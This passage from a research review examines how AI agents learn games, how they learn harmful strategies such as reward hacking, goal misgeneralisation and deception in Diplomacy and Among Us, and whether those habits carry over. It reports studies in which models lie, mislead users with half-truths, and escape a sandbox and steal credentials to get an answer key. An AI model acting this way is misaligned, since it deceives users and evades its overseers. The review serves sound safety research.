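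They also explain why models that fail at games can be so good at programming. Writing code is like a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and developers have trained models on it extensively. The World of Warcraft run fits this explanation well, since Astra succeeded by turning the game into a programming task.

Human players bring years of experience with objects, places and other people, and designers build games around it. Popular Science gives the example of an RL agent driven by curiosity, which might need four million key presses to finish a game, or about 37 hours of play. People usually learn even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. (The gap is only about fourfold in playing time, which is smaller than "four million" makes it sound.)

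After updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius said of the models, "They absolutely suck. All of them" (NYU Tandon, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*).

Neither Popular Science nor NYU Tandon names the models behind the claim of almost certain failure. The omission matters because the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% within six months. *AI Gamestore* (February 2026) supports Togelius, reporting that the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of its games. They did especially badly where they had to learn how the game world worked, remember things or plan.

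By September, the broad claim was no longer true. Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's private games, which it had never seen, as far as anyone knows. GPT-5.6 Sol has also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. This is weaker evidence, because it was a single demonstration and the training data surely included text about the first Slay the Spire.

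But Togelius and his colleagues also propose a much harder test, and no result comes close to passing it. A system would have to play any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store without earlier training, and learn each in about the time a person needs. These games can take tens of hours, and many don't wait while the player thinks. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average performance was two-thirds lower in games that kept running than in games that paused. SIMA 2 can act in real time, but it managed only short tasks in games it hadn't trained on.

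Games that wait for the player to act can still be difficult. Epoch AI tested agents on Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which damage removes cards from the player's deck and the day ends when the deck is empty. The same cards therefore represent the player's health, time and options, and the agents managed this poorly. Each rule is fairly easy to understand, but a player also has to work out what the rules together imply for every small decision.

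A programmer who blogs as vjeux has offered $10,000 for an AI that can beat Gambonanza, a game on Steam, without prior knowledge of it. He beat the game himself in about two hours of casual play. Success at this one game would be a small step toward Togelius's hundred games.

### Pokémon, NetHack and Game Arena

Pokémon is a good example of how models can come to need less help from a harness. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the game. Strands Agents reports that Claude Fable 5 also finished it from screenshots. These runs avoid the problem of hidden information and show that a model can pursue a goal over a very long game. They don't show that it can learn a new game, because FireRed is over 20 years old and guides cover every step. Fable 5 still didn't complete every ARC-AGI-3 puzzle.

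NetHack has a similar problem. BALROG, a recent test suite for language models listed by Luo and colleagues, includes the game and describes the dungeon in text. This removes most of the difficulty of seeing, but the model still has to plan and deal with the rules. However, fans have documented those rules in great detail, which gives language models an advantage that RL agents didn't have. A high score would be hard to interpret without also testing the model on a version of NetHack with different rules.

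Kaggle's Game Arena has models play against each other. Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, announced in February in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf and poker would join chess. In Werewolf, players have hidden roles, and the villagers try to identify the werewolves among them. The models play it entirely in conversation. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led both the chess and Werewolf rankings at the time. Kelly doesn't describe what information the harness supplies in chess or poker.

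Competition between models has the advantage that the test gets harder as the models improve. But it measures only relative strength. The chess ranking uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference d between two players' ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points higher should score about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. This is true whether the two players are beginners or grandmasters, so the top-rated model could still be a weak player. Every language model's training data also includes text about chess, as it does about Pokémon.

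The main results differ in what the model received and what it could have known beforehand.

| Result | What the harness supplied | Earlier knowledge of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 | The grid as text, and the model's own notes | Private games, but the format is public |
| Astra, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | The grid as text, retained reasoning and summaries | The same |
| GPT-5.6 Sol finishes Pokémon FireRed | Images of the game | Extensive guides |
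| Astra clears a World of Warcraft zone | Server messages, quest database and navigation files | Extensive guides |
| Gemini 3 Pro leads Game Arena's Werewolf ranking | Conversation | A well-known party game |

### What a convincing test would control for

A convincing test of general game-learning would start with new games. Researchers can generate games automatically, or check that a model can't recall the rules, as *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) did with the moves of the pieces in its test game. But games from a single generator tend to resemble each other. Luo and colleagues contrast TextWorld, which generates text adventures with a controlled vocabulary, with Jericho, which uses adventures written by many people. Jericho's games require more adaptation, but published games are more likely to be in the training data. A good test would commission unpublished games from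 many designers who don't know each other's work.

The model should also see the same screen as a person, use the same controls and have the same amount of time to act. Researchers might relax one of these conditions in some experiments, for example by pausing the game, to find out which part is difficult. They should then report those results separately, because a model that can plan but can't react in time has a different weakness from one that can't plan.

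People who haven't seen the test games should choose the harness, and it should stay the same for every game, because a harness can help much more in some games than in others. The Duke harness, which was developed on a small set of the public games, helped enormously in one new game and not at all in another. Researchers should also run each model with a minimal harness and state whether the model may write code, because using a program to solve a game tests a different ability from playing it. In June 2026, AI Digest, which sets tasks for a group of AI agents and publishes what they do, found that many of its agents had used solver programs instead of playing the games themselves.

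Learning takes time, so the test should measure progress over hours. Two models might both finish a game after ten hours, one because it improved steadily and the other because it already played well at the start. Giving both a new game that shares some rules with the first would show which had learned something it could reuse. The human comparison should include people who gave up, and it should record how people learn as well as whether they win. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) makes a start by having people think aloud as they work out ARC-AGI-3 games. Recordings like these could show whether a model that fails has misunderstood the goal or has understood it and played badly.

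Researchers would also need developers to disclose how much the model had trained on games. A model that learned quickly after practising on 10,000 games would still be useful, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it would cope with tasks other than games.

Even a test that met all these conditions would measure only how well a model learns games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though, according to OpenAI, it had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Before treating a game score as a measure of general ability, researchers would have to check that the models that learn new games fastest also learn unfamiliar work fastest.

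## How do agents learn harmful strategies in games?

Agents can learn harmful strategies in games in three main ways. The reward may contain a mistake that the agent learns to exploit. Even if the reward is correct, the agent may learn a different goal that earned as much reward during training. Or the game itself may reward betrayal and killing, so an agent that plays well will betray and kill. These problems need different remedies, because correcting the reward won't help an agent that has learned the wrong goal, and an agent that has learned the right goal may still be cruel if cruelty helps it win.

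### The boat that never finished

The best-known flawed reward comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. An agent trained to maximize the score found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

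A boat can score more by circling than by racing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a boat that races normally hits 30 targets and finishes after 100 seconds with 300 points. A circuit of the lagoon takes 8 seconds and earns 30 points, so a circling boat can complete 12 circuits in 100 seconds and earn 360. If the game allows 200 seconds, the circling boat earns 750 points, while the racing boat still has 300 because its race is over.

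A bonus for finishing would have to exceed 60 points in the shorter game and 450 in the longer one. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, a bonus 100 seconds away would also count for only about 37% of its value.

The targets work as a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides an agent towards a distant goal. Google DeepMind (2020) points out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives each situation a number, called its potential, and rewards the agent for the change:

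shaping reward = γ × potential after the action − potential before it

Suppose the potential rises by 1 for each tenth of the course and γ is 1. The boat earns 1 for advancing a tenth of the course and loses 1 for going back the same distance, so going in circles earns nothing overall. In CoastRunners, the agent kept its points when it turned back. In Minecraft, DreamerV3's designers avoided this problem more simply, by rewarding each item only the first time the agent obtained it.

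These fixes work only if the designer can say what the agent should ultimately achieve. When that is difficult, OpenAI suggests learning from human demonstrations or feedback, or working out a sensible reward from many similar games. It warns that the last approach could go wrong, since an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road hardly matters anywhere.

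An approximate reward is almost never completely safe. Theorists have proved that if policies can be partly random, and two non-constant rewards rank them differently, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. Training may not find such a change, but the designer can't rule out that it will.

### Surfing on boxes

An agent can also exploit a mistake in the game's physics. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams by self-play in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiders earned a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for using the boxes and ramps in the game.

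After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building. The researchers expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and any box they gripped moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

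Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits from OpenAI's announcement. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly, unless the researchers penalised them for leaving the area. Hiders also exploited object collisions to remove ramps from the play area. Seekers learned to launch themselves by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

The reward in this game was reasonable, since hiders should hide and seekers should find them. But the same training produced both the shelters, which the researchers admired as tool use, and box surfing, which they listed among the behaviours they wanted to prevent. The reward did not indicate which behaviours the designers would like. The researchers could stop hiders from running away by adding a penalty of 10, but only once they knew that hiders did this.

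### Do more capable agents exploit a bad reward more?

Agents often learn harmful strategies when they are trained on a flawed reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a COVID-19 outbreak, blood sugar control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each flawed reward, then measured how well the agents did on the true reward, the one the designers cared about. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got better at earning the flawed one.

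In one of the traffic simulations, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed across all cars. The agent controlled a car trying to join a busy highway. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars slow to 25 metres per second to let the agent's car in at 20. The average speed is 24.8. If the agent's car stops instead, the others drive at 30 and the average rises to 28.6, but the people in the stopped car never arrive.

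In four of the five cases, agents behaved well up to a certain network size. Beyond that size, they used a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. Tests on a smaller agent might therefore not show what a larger one will do.

However, a flawed reward doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better and scored more, because a plane that survives passes more checkpoints, though some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. With another Riverraid reward, a larger network did no harm, but longer training eventually did. So the evidence supports the more limited claim that greater capability makes an existing flaw more likely to matter. The networks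 were small and trained from scratch on a single task, so the study doesn't show how often today's language models would learn bad behaviour from a flawed reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also behave badly with a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a simple game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin somewhere else.

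The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. Unlike in reward hacking, the agent stops earning the reward.

RL can't distinguish two goals that earn the same reward. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same on every training level, and going right is probably easier to learn because the agent doesn't have to recognise a coin. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the error. In 1,000 training levels, that moves about 20 coins. An agent that always runs right will miss many of them, while an agent that looks for coins can collect them all. This small difference in reward always favours the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports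 that agents could find coins anywhere in a level even when training varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of it.

The levels have to vary in the right way. CoinRun generated a new layout for every level, which is why the agents learned to run and jump so well, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. There is also no general rule for how much variety is enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues varied the position of a piece of cheese within a region near the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

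An agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal doesn't perfectly match the intended one in training. In another game, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with them. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had learned to pursue the keys themselves, which had been a means to the reward in training.

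A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a newly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%, possibly only because it died or got stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

Perhaps such an agent could notice that something is unfamiliar and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found that help from a supervisor improved results in CoinRun. However, when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that its internal state didn't represent the coin at all, in which case it couldn't have been unsure whether to go to the coin.

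### A wrong goal, or too little practice?

In richer games, it is harder to tell whether an agent has learned the wrong goal or has learned little. In one small experiment, researchers took a version of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft agent, trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe. They tried to retrain it in five stages to make an iron sword, which requires many of the same steps. The agent either stuck to its old behaviour or wandered at random. The researchers suspected it was still pursuing a goal from its earlier training.

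A simpler explanation is that the agent had too little practice. Each stage lasted 10,000 game steps, or about eight minutes of play, in at most ten copies of the game, whereas OpenAI's original reinforcement learning used years of play.

The same researchers also rewarded an agent for collecting items, with no reward for staying alive. It gathered items well, but didn't learn to eat or build shelters, and it kept dying of hunger or during the night. Safety researchers often worry that agents will learn to protect themselves whatever their goal is, since a dead agent can't pursue it. This result is only weak evidence against that worry, because an agent that has never discovered eating can't learn that eating helps it collect more items. An agent rewarded directly for exploring and surviving did learn to avoid monsters, drowning and falls.

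### When the story rewards harm

MACHIAVELLI, introduced in 2023 by Alexander Pan and others, tests how agents behave in games where the highest-scoring choice may be cruel. It contains 134 text adventures with more than 572,000 scenes. The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list. Labels record whether each choice involves acts like deception, stealing or killing, whether it makes other characters worse off, and how much power it gives the agent, such as money or social influence. Researchers can then compare an agent's totals on these measures with its score in the game.

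Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained a separate RL agent on each of ten of these games. They compared these agents with others that had some form of ethical guidance and with agents based on Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Points are shown as a percentage of those available, and the other two columns are scaled so that a random player's total is 100.

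| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| RL for points only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| RL with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| RL steered afterwards, half strength | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| RL steered afterwards, full strength | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| Llama 2 with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

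The agent trained only for points got two and a half times as many as a random player, and committed 62% more violations. Its reward correctly measured success in these games. Some of the extra violations may come from longer playthroughs, since the totals cover every scene and an agent that survives longer has more chances to do harm.

The artificial conscience, from the original MACHIAVELLI work, is a classifier that predicts whether an action is harmful. During training, a predicted harm lowers the agent's estimate of how good the action is. Mujtaba and colleagues instead leave the trained agent alone and mix its choices with those of a classifier:

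final probability = (1 − α) × RL agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

Suppose the RL agent assigns an 80% probability to killing a guard and the classifier assigns 10%. At α = 0.5, the combined policy kills the guard 45% of the time. At α = 1, the RL agent has no influence.

Mujtaba and colleagues describe a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour, but their results suggest that an agent can achieve most of the improvement in behaviour with little loss of reward. The artificial conscience removed about nine-tenths of the extra violations and lowered the score by only 2 points from 29.7. Their own method reduced violations slightly more, but at half strength the agent lost nearly half its points, and at full strength it played no better than one choosing at random. The advantage of their method is that developers can use it without retraining the agent.

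False alarms may explain part of the downside. The classifiers average about 89% accuracy, but the data contains only about 100 killings and almost 20,000 harmless choices. A classifier that was right 90% of the time on both kinds of choice would catch about 90 killings but also flag about 2,000 harmless choices.

Reducing one kind of harm can also increase another. When the researchers steered agents away from killing, the agents tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the stories often offer these milder wrongs instead. The same method, used in reverse on agents with an artificial conscience, raised some violations, including deception and killing, almost to the level of the agent trained only for points.

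We can't infer much about current models from the Llama 2 results. Llama 2 scored about as well as a random player, so it may have committed few violations only because it was bad at these games.

### Did Cicero deceive its partners?

Diplomacy is a board game that rewards broken promises. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate non-binding agreements in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an agent that combined a language model with a planning program. It played 40 online games against people, scored more than twice the average score and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

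Playing well against people required more than self-play. Agents trained only that way can develop customs that no human shares, which makes them poor allies. Cicero's planner therefore included a penalty for departing from human play. In simplified form, it looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected result − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the values of the moves are fixed, the best policy has a simple form:

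probability of a move ∝ human probability × exp(value of the move ÷ λ)

Here ∝ means "proportional to". In an invented example, people in a certain position keep their promise 90% of the time and attack their ally 10% of the time. Keeping the promise is worth 1 and attacking is worth 2. With λ = 10, the agent attacks about 11% of the time, almost as rarely as people do. That rises to 23% with λ = 1 and 86% with λ = 0.25.

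The penalty is good at preventing strange behaviour. A similar one would probably have kept the boat out of the lagoon, since people finish races. VPT's penalty for departing from the policy it learned from videos helped it keep useful skills. But the penalty can't make an agent more honest than the people it copies. In this example, the agent attacks at least 10% of the time however strong the penalty is, because people attack that often and attacking earns more reward.

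Meta also tried to make Cicero honest by basing its messages on the moves it was planning at the time. Meta's researchers said Cicero was largely honest and helpful to its partners and didn't intentionally backstab them. Peter Park and others disputed this in a 2024 review of AI deception. Their main example is a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England, then offered to defend England against an attack. Once England trusted the offer, Cicero reported back to Germany.

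The disagreement is partly about what counts as deception. An agent that sincerely promises peace and later finds a better move has broken a promise without lying. That defence applies to many of Cicero's betrayals, though an ally would still be right not to rely on its promises. It doesn't fit the England example well, because Cicero had discussed the attack before it made the offer. Whether or not Cicero had any intentions, its messages misled England in a way that helped Cicero win. Basing each message on a planned move evidently didn't prevent this.

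### Language models play Among Us

Newer studies mostly use Among Us, a game in which a few impostors hide among a crew. The crewmates complete tasks, and the impostors try to kill them without being seen. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote on whom to throw out. An impostor is unlikely to win without misleading the others.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) gave language models the rules of *Among Us* without examples or suggestions to deceive, and the models came up with deceptive strategies themselves. The researchers define lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead for advantage. Changing the subject with a true remark to mislead other players is therefore deception but not lying.

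In one study, 18 models played 2,054 text-based games, each with five crewmates and two impostors. Each model received one Elo rating for deception as an impostor and another for detection as a crewmate. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but only about as good at catching impostors. The researchers conclude that frontier models are improving more at deception than at detection.

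That conclusion is worrying, but the ratings are only indirect evidence for it. An impostor's rating rises with every win, including wins that come more from efficient killing than from deception. The models trained with RL on reasoning tasks also tend to be newer and more capable in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that RL caused the difference. The researchers didn't train any of the models on Among Us. The models could already mislead people, and the game's rules made that useful for winning.

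*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) found much less effective deception in 1,100 games played by Llama 3.2, an older open model. Its impostors were usually vague or evasive and rarely told outright lies. They deceived more under pressure, but this wasn't reliably linked to winning, which depended far more on the number of impostors and whether the crew voted anyone out. The researchers see a conflict between training for truthfulness and the demands of the game. But the model may also have been vague because it was too weak to keep track of a convincing lie. The study tested only one family of models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

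Both studies used only text, so they could capture only part of what a human impostor does. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (*Lies We Can See*, 2026) rebuilt the game in Minecraft, with two impostors among eight players. The agents received images and acted by writing Mineflayer programs. In recorded games, the researchers identified 23 types of deception, including pretending to do a task, following a victim, reporting the body of a player they had killed, inventing an alibi and claiming to have witnessed something.

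The study ran 192 matches with two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, and varied the harness. The agents relied heavily on the harness. When impostors could see only what was visible from their own position, they made no kills in ten games. In the main experiment, both sides could therefore see the full map and everyone's last known position, which human players can't. In half of the impostor set-ups, the prompt also explained deceptive tactics with worked examples, so those matches aren't evidence that the agents devised deception themselves.

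Ahn and colleagues conclude that actions contributed more to winning than words did. Part of this is almost true by definition, because several of their categories describe how an impostor kills and gets away, and impostors win mainly by killing. Their comparison of models is more informative. Camouflage, or behaving like an ordinary crewmate, best separated winning impostors from losing ones. Some strong models relied mainly on camouflage, while others did well by lying in meetings. A safety check limited to an agent's messages would therefore miss some of the most effective deception.

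Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also looked for deception inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on examples in which the model was told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. On Among Us games, which it hadn't seen in training, the probe scored a randomly chosen deceptive output higher than an honest one more than 95% of the time. But nearly all the deception came from impostors, so the probe may partly detect that the model is playing an impostor. The researchers also tried to stop the deception by strengthening or weakening related features inside a Llama model, but impostors either carried on as before or started to produce nonsense.

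### When is a strategy harmful?

In some games a player has to deceive to play well, so a count of deceptive acts can include harmless ones. Kuhn poker, the three-card game in which Liu and colleagues trained language models, is a clear example. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Suppose the first player has the queen, so the second is equally likely to have been dealt the jack or the king. The first player checks and the second bets another chip. Calling costs one chip and wins three if the second player is bluffing with the jack.

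If the second player always bets with the king and bets with the jack a fraction b of the time, the value of calling, compared with folding, is proportional to

3b − 1

The second player's best strategy is to bluff with the jack exactly a third of the time. If they bluff less often, the first player should always fold the queen, and the second player's king earns nothing extra. If they bluff more often, the first player should always call, and the bluffs lose money. Self-play that works well will lead an agent towards bluffing at this rate, even when the reward contains no mistake. Neither player has grounds to complain, since both agreed to a game that includes bluffing.

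Killing a monster in Minecraft is even easier to excuse, because nobody gets hurt. The same is true of the burning boat and the characters in MACHIAVELLI. MACHIAVELLI's labels describe what a choice means in the story, which is useful for studying what an agent is willing to do for points, but the results don't measure harm done.

Cicero is a harder case because its opponents were real people. They had agreed to a game full of lies about troop movements. But Park and his colleagues also describe Cicero going offline for ten minutes and then saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The lie was trivial, but it misled a person about who they were dealing with rather than about the next move, and the rules of Diplomacy hardly cover that.

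For training, the more important question is what the agent has learned from a permitted strategy. It may have learned to bluff only in games that allow bluffing, or to mislead anyone whenever that helps it. Both habits earn the same reward in poker, just as going right and reaching the coin did in CoinRun, so watching the agent play more poker won't show which one it has learned. The CoinRun results suggest adding training situations where the two habits lead to different behaviour, such as games where a lie would help but the rules forbid it and the reward penalises it. Experiments outside the game would be needed to find out whether agents carry such habits beyond it.

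## Do harmful strategies learned in games carry over to other settings?

Harmful behaviour can spread well beyond the task in which a model learned it. But most of the evidence comes from models that learned to cheat at programming, and very little comes from models that learned to deceive or dominate in games. In one direct test, a language model trained on hidden-role games afterwards told fewer outright lies but more half-truths in ordinary assistant conversations.

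Rewarding a model for exploiting bugs, deceiving opponents or crushing them in a simulation may make it more likely to do the same where people can get hurt. Models without game training also lie, so testing whether game training makes this worse requires comparing similar models with and without it.

### What each view predicts

*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes a version of the party game Werewolf with an extra role, the Jester, who also has to deceive the other players. The AI models playing it write down lessons from their games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 built up a list of deceptive strategies this way. The researchers caution that someone could use the same method to produce deceptive prompts for use outside the game. People can at least read and delete such a list, which they can't do with a habit that training has built into a model's weights.

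Others think the behaviour will stay in the game. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which presents a model trained to play Werewolf, calls bluffing in such games "fundamentally different from real-world deception". That may be true of what bluffing means to the players, but it doesn't show what a model learns from it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates one deceptive game-playing system as a minimal risk because the game resets after each round and the system's method works only with fixed roles and a limited set of visible actions. This reasoning is convincing for a program that can only play its game, but less so for a language model, which uses the same weights and the same words to bluff in Werewolf and to answer a customer.

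A possibility between these two views is that a model confines its deception to games but has a loose idea of what counts as one, so it also deceives in a negotiation or in any task with a score.

| What the model has learned | In ordinary conversations | In real work that resembles a game |
|---|---|---|
| To deceive whenever it pays | More deception | More deception |
| To deceive only in games | No change | No change |
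| To deceive wherever something resembles a game | No change | More deception |

A model that cheats in negotiations would therefore pass a safety test made up of ordinary conversations. Training only on games that allow deception won't teach the model when deception is unacceptable, so it would have to learn that from text about games or from separate training that penalises lying to users.

### Models that learned to cheat at programming

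The closest experiments are on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and others described it in 2025, after training models to write insecure code without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

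Like training on insecure code, which can hurt people, training on exploits that hurt nobody can lead models to behave harmfully in other settings. In "School of Reward Hacks" (2025), Taylor and others trained models to exploit the scoring of harmless tasks such as writing poetry and simple code. According to a forum post, *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, the models then fantasised about establishing dictatorships and encouraged harmful actions.

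In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Its researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The model learned to cheat, and also became deceptive and sabotaged work. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced this wider misbehaviour, while strictly forbidding cheating made it worse. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that the model is closed and that Anthropic published few training details, which makes the result hard for others to check.

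In a follow-up study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 production environments, for programming and other tasks, that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model had never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

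Yet Hacker-Opus seemed to behave well when there was no clear grader and no high score to gain by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This fits the bottom row of the table better than the top one, with a grader as the cue. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it infers what its grader is likely to reward and acts on that. The company reports that several leading models have reasoned about their graders during training without being prompted to.

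Hacker-Opus had much more RL than its earlier version, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of cheating from the effect of the extra training. Comparing Hacker-Opus with a copy of the earlier version trained for just as long in environments where cheating was impossible would separate these effects.

None of these studies involved games. They show that a narrow bad habit can spread, but there are reasons to expect less spread from many games. A model that cheats at programming is usually working against what the user wants, while a poker player who bluffs is doing something the rules allow. Bluffing is more like the permitted cheating in Anthropic's experiment, which spread less. Programming tasks also resemble the work people later give these models much more than a game of Werewolf does.

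Other features of games could make harmful strategies more likely to carry over. Games tend to have explicit scores and clear winners, so they might be very good at teaching a model to chase a score. Some game exploits also aren't really permitted. The hide-and-seek agents that surfed on boxes were exploiting a mistake in the game's physics, which is much closer to cheating on a coding task than bluffing is.

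### Models that learned to deceive in games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the honesty of a game-trained model. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to imitate winning play by stronger models in three hidden-role games, including Werewolf. They then trained it on these games with reinforcement learning, sometimes on the hidden side and sometimes on the side trying to find the hidden players. The reward depended on who won, with a penalty for replies the game couldn't parse.

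Afterwards, the researchers gave the model 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known problem with a product's zipper. Another model played the human and judged the answers. A partial lie means concealing or being evasive about the truth.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any game training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
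| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 rounds of RL | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 rounds of RL | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

During RL, outright falsehoods in the conversations fell by 15.9 percentage points and partial lies rose by 18.1. In the games, the model similarly made fewer statements it knew to be false when it was a hidden player (down from 13% of its speeches before RL to 7% at the end) but more often accused players it knew to be innocent (up from 22% to 40%). A suspicion is harder for the other players to disprove than a claim about what happened in the game, which they can check. The model's preference for deception that is hard to disprove seems to have carried over to the conversations.

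This is hardly more honest. A vague answer about a faulty zipper may lead a customer to buy the bag just as a lie would, and the customer will find the vague answer harder to complain about.

It is unclear whether the model deceived people more often overall. Truthful answers fell from 76 to 60 during the first 180 rounds and then partly recovered. Neither 60 nor the later figure differs significantly from 76, but a test of this size could easily miss a real change of a few percentage points. The model was more truthful at the end than before any game training. That gain came entirely from the imitation stage, where it copied GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3, so it may have picked up their more careful way of talking rather than learning honesty from the games.

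The experiment had no comparison model trained with the same amount of RL on games that don't reward deception, so we can't be sure that deception in the games caused the change. The model's skill at deception was also fairly narrow. As the hidden side, its win rate rose from 51.9% to 74.4% against the opponent it had trained with, but stayed at 37.5% against a new one.

Results from Qwen3-4B, which has only about 4 billion parameters, may not apply to larger models. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier researchers found the effect much more clearly in GPT-4o than in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The fact that Qwen3-4B did not become broadly dishonest is therefore weak evidence that a leading model wouldn't.

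Other game-training studies mostly measure skill. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that RL made models better at working out hidden roles and, with suitable rewards, at steering votes. A model could use either skill honestly or dishonestly. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on a small set of examples from economic games, chosen to make it either self-interested or moral. This substantially changed its willingness to cooperate, but the tests used the same types of game.

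### Competition without a game

Sales and elections are also contests, but they affect real people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then measured problems such as false product claims and disinformation. These increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The two exceptions were both for the other model, whose share fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53%.

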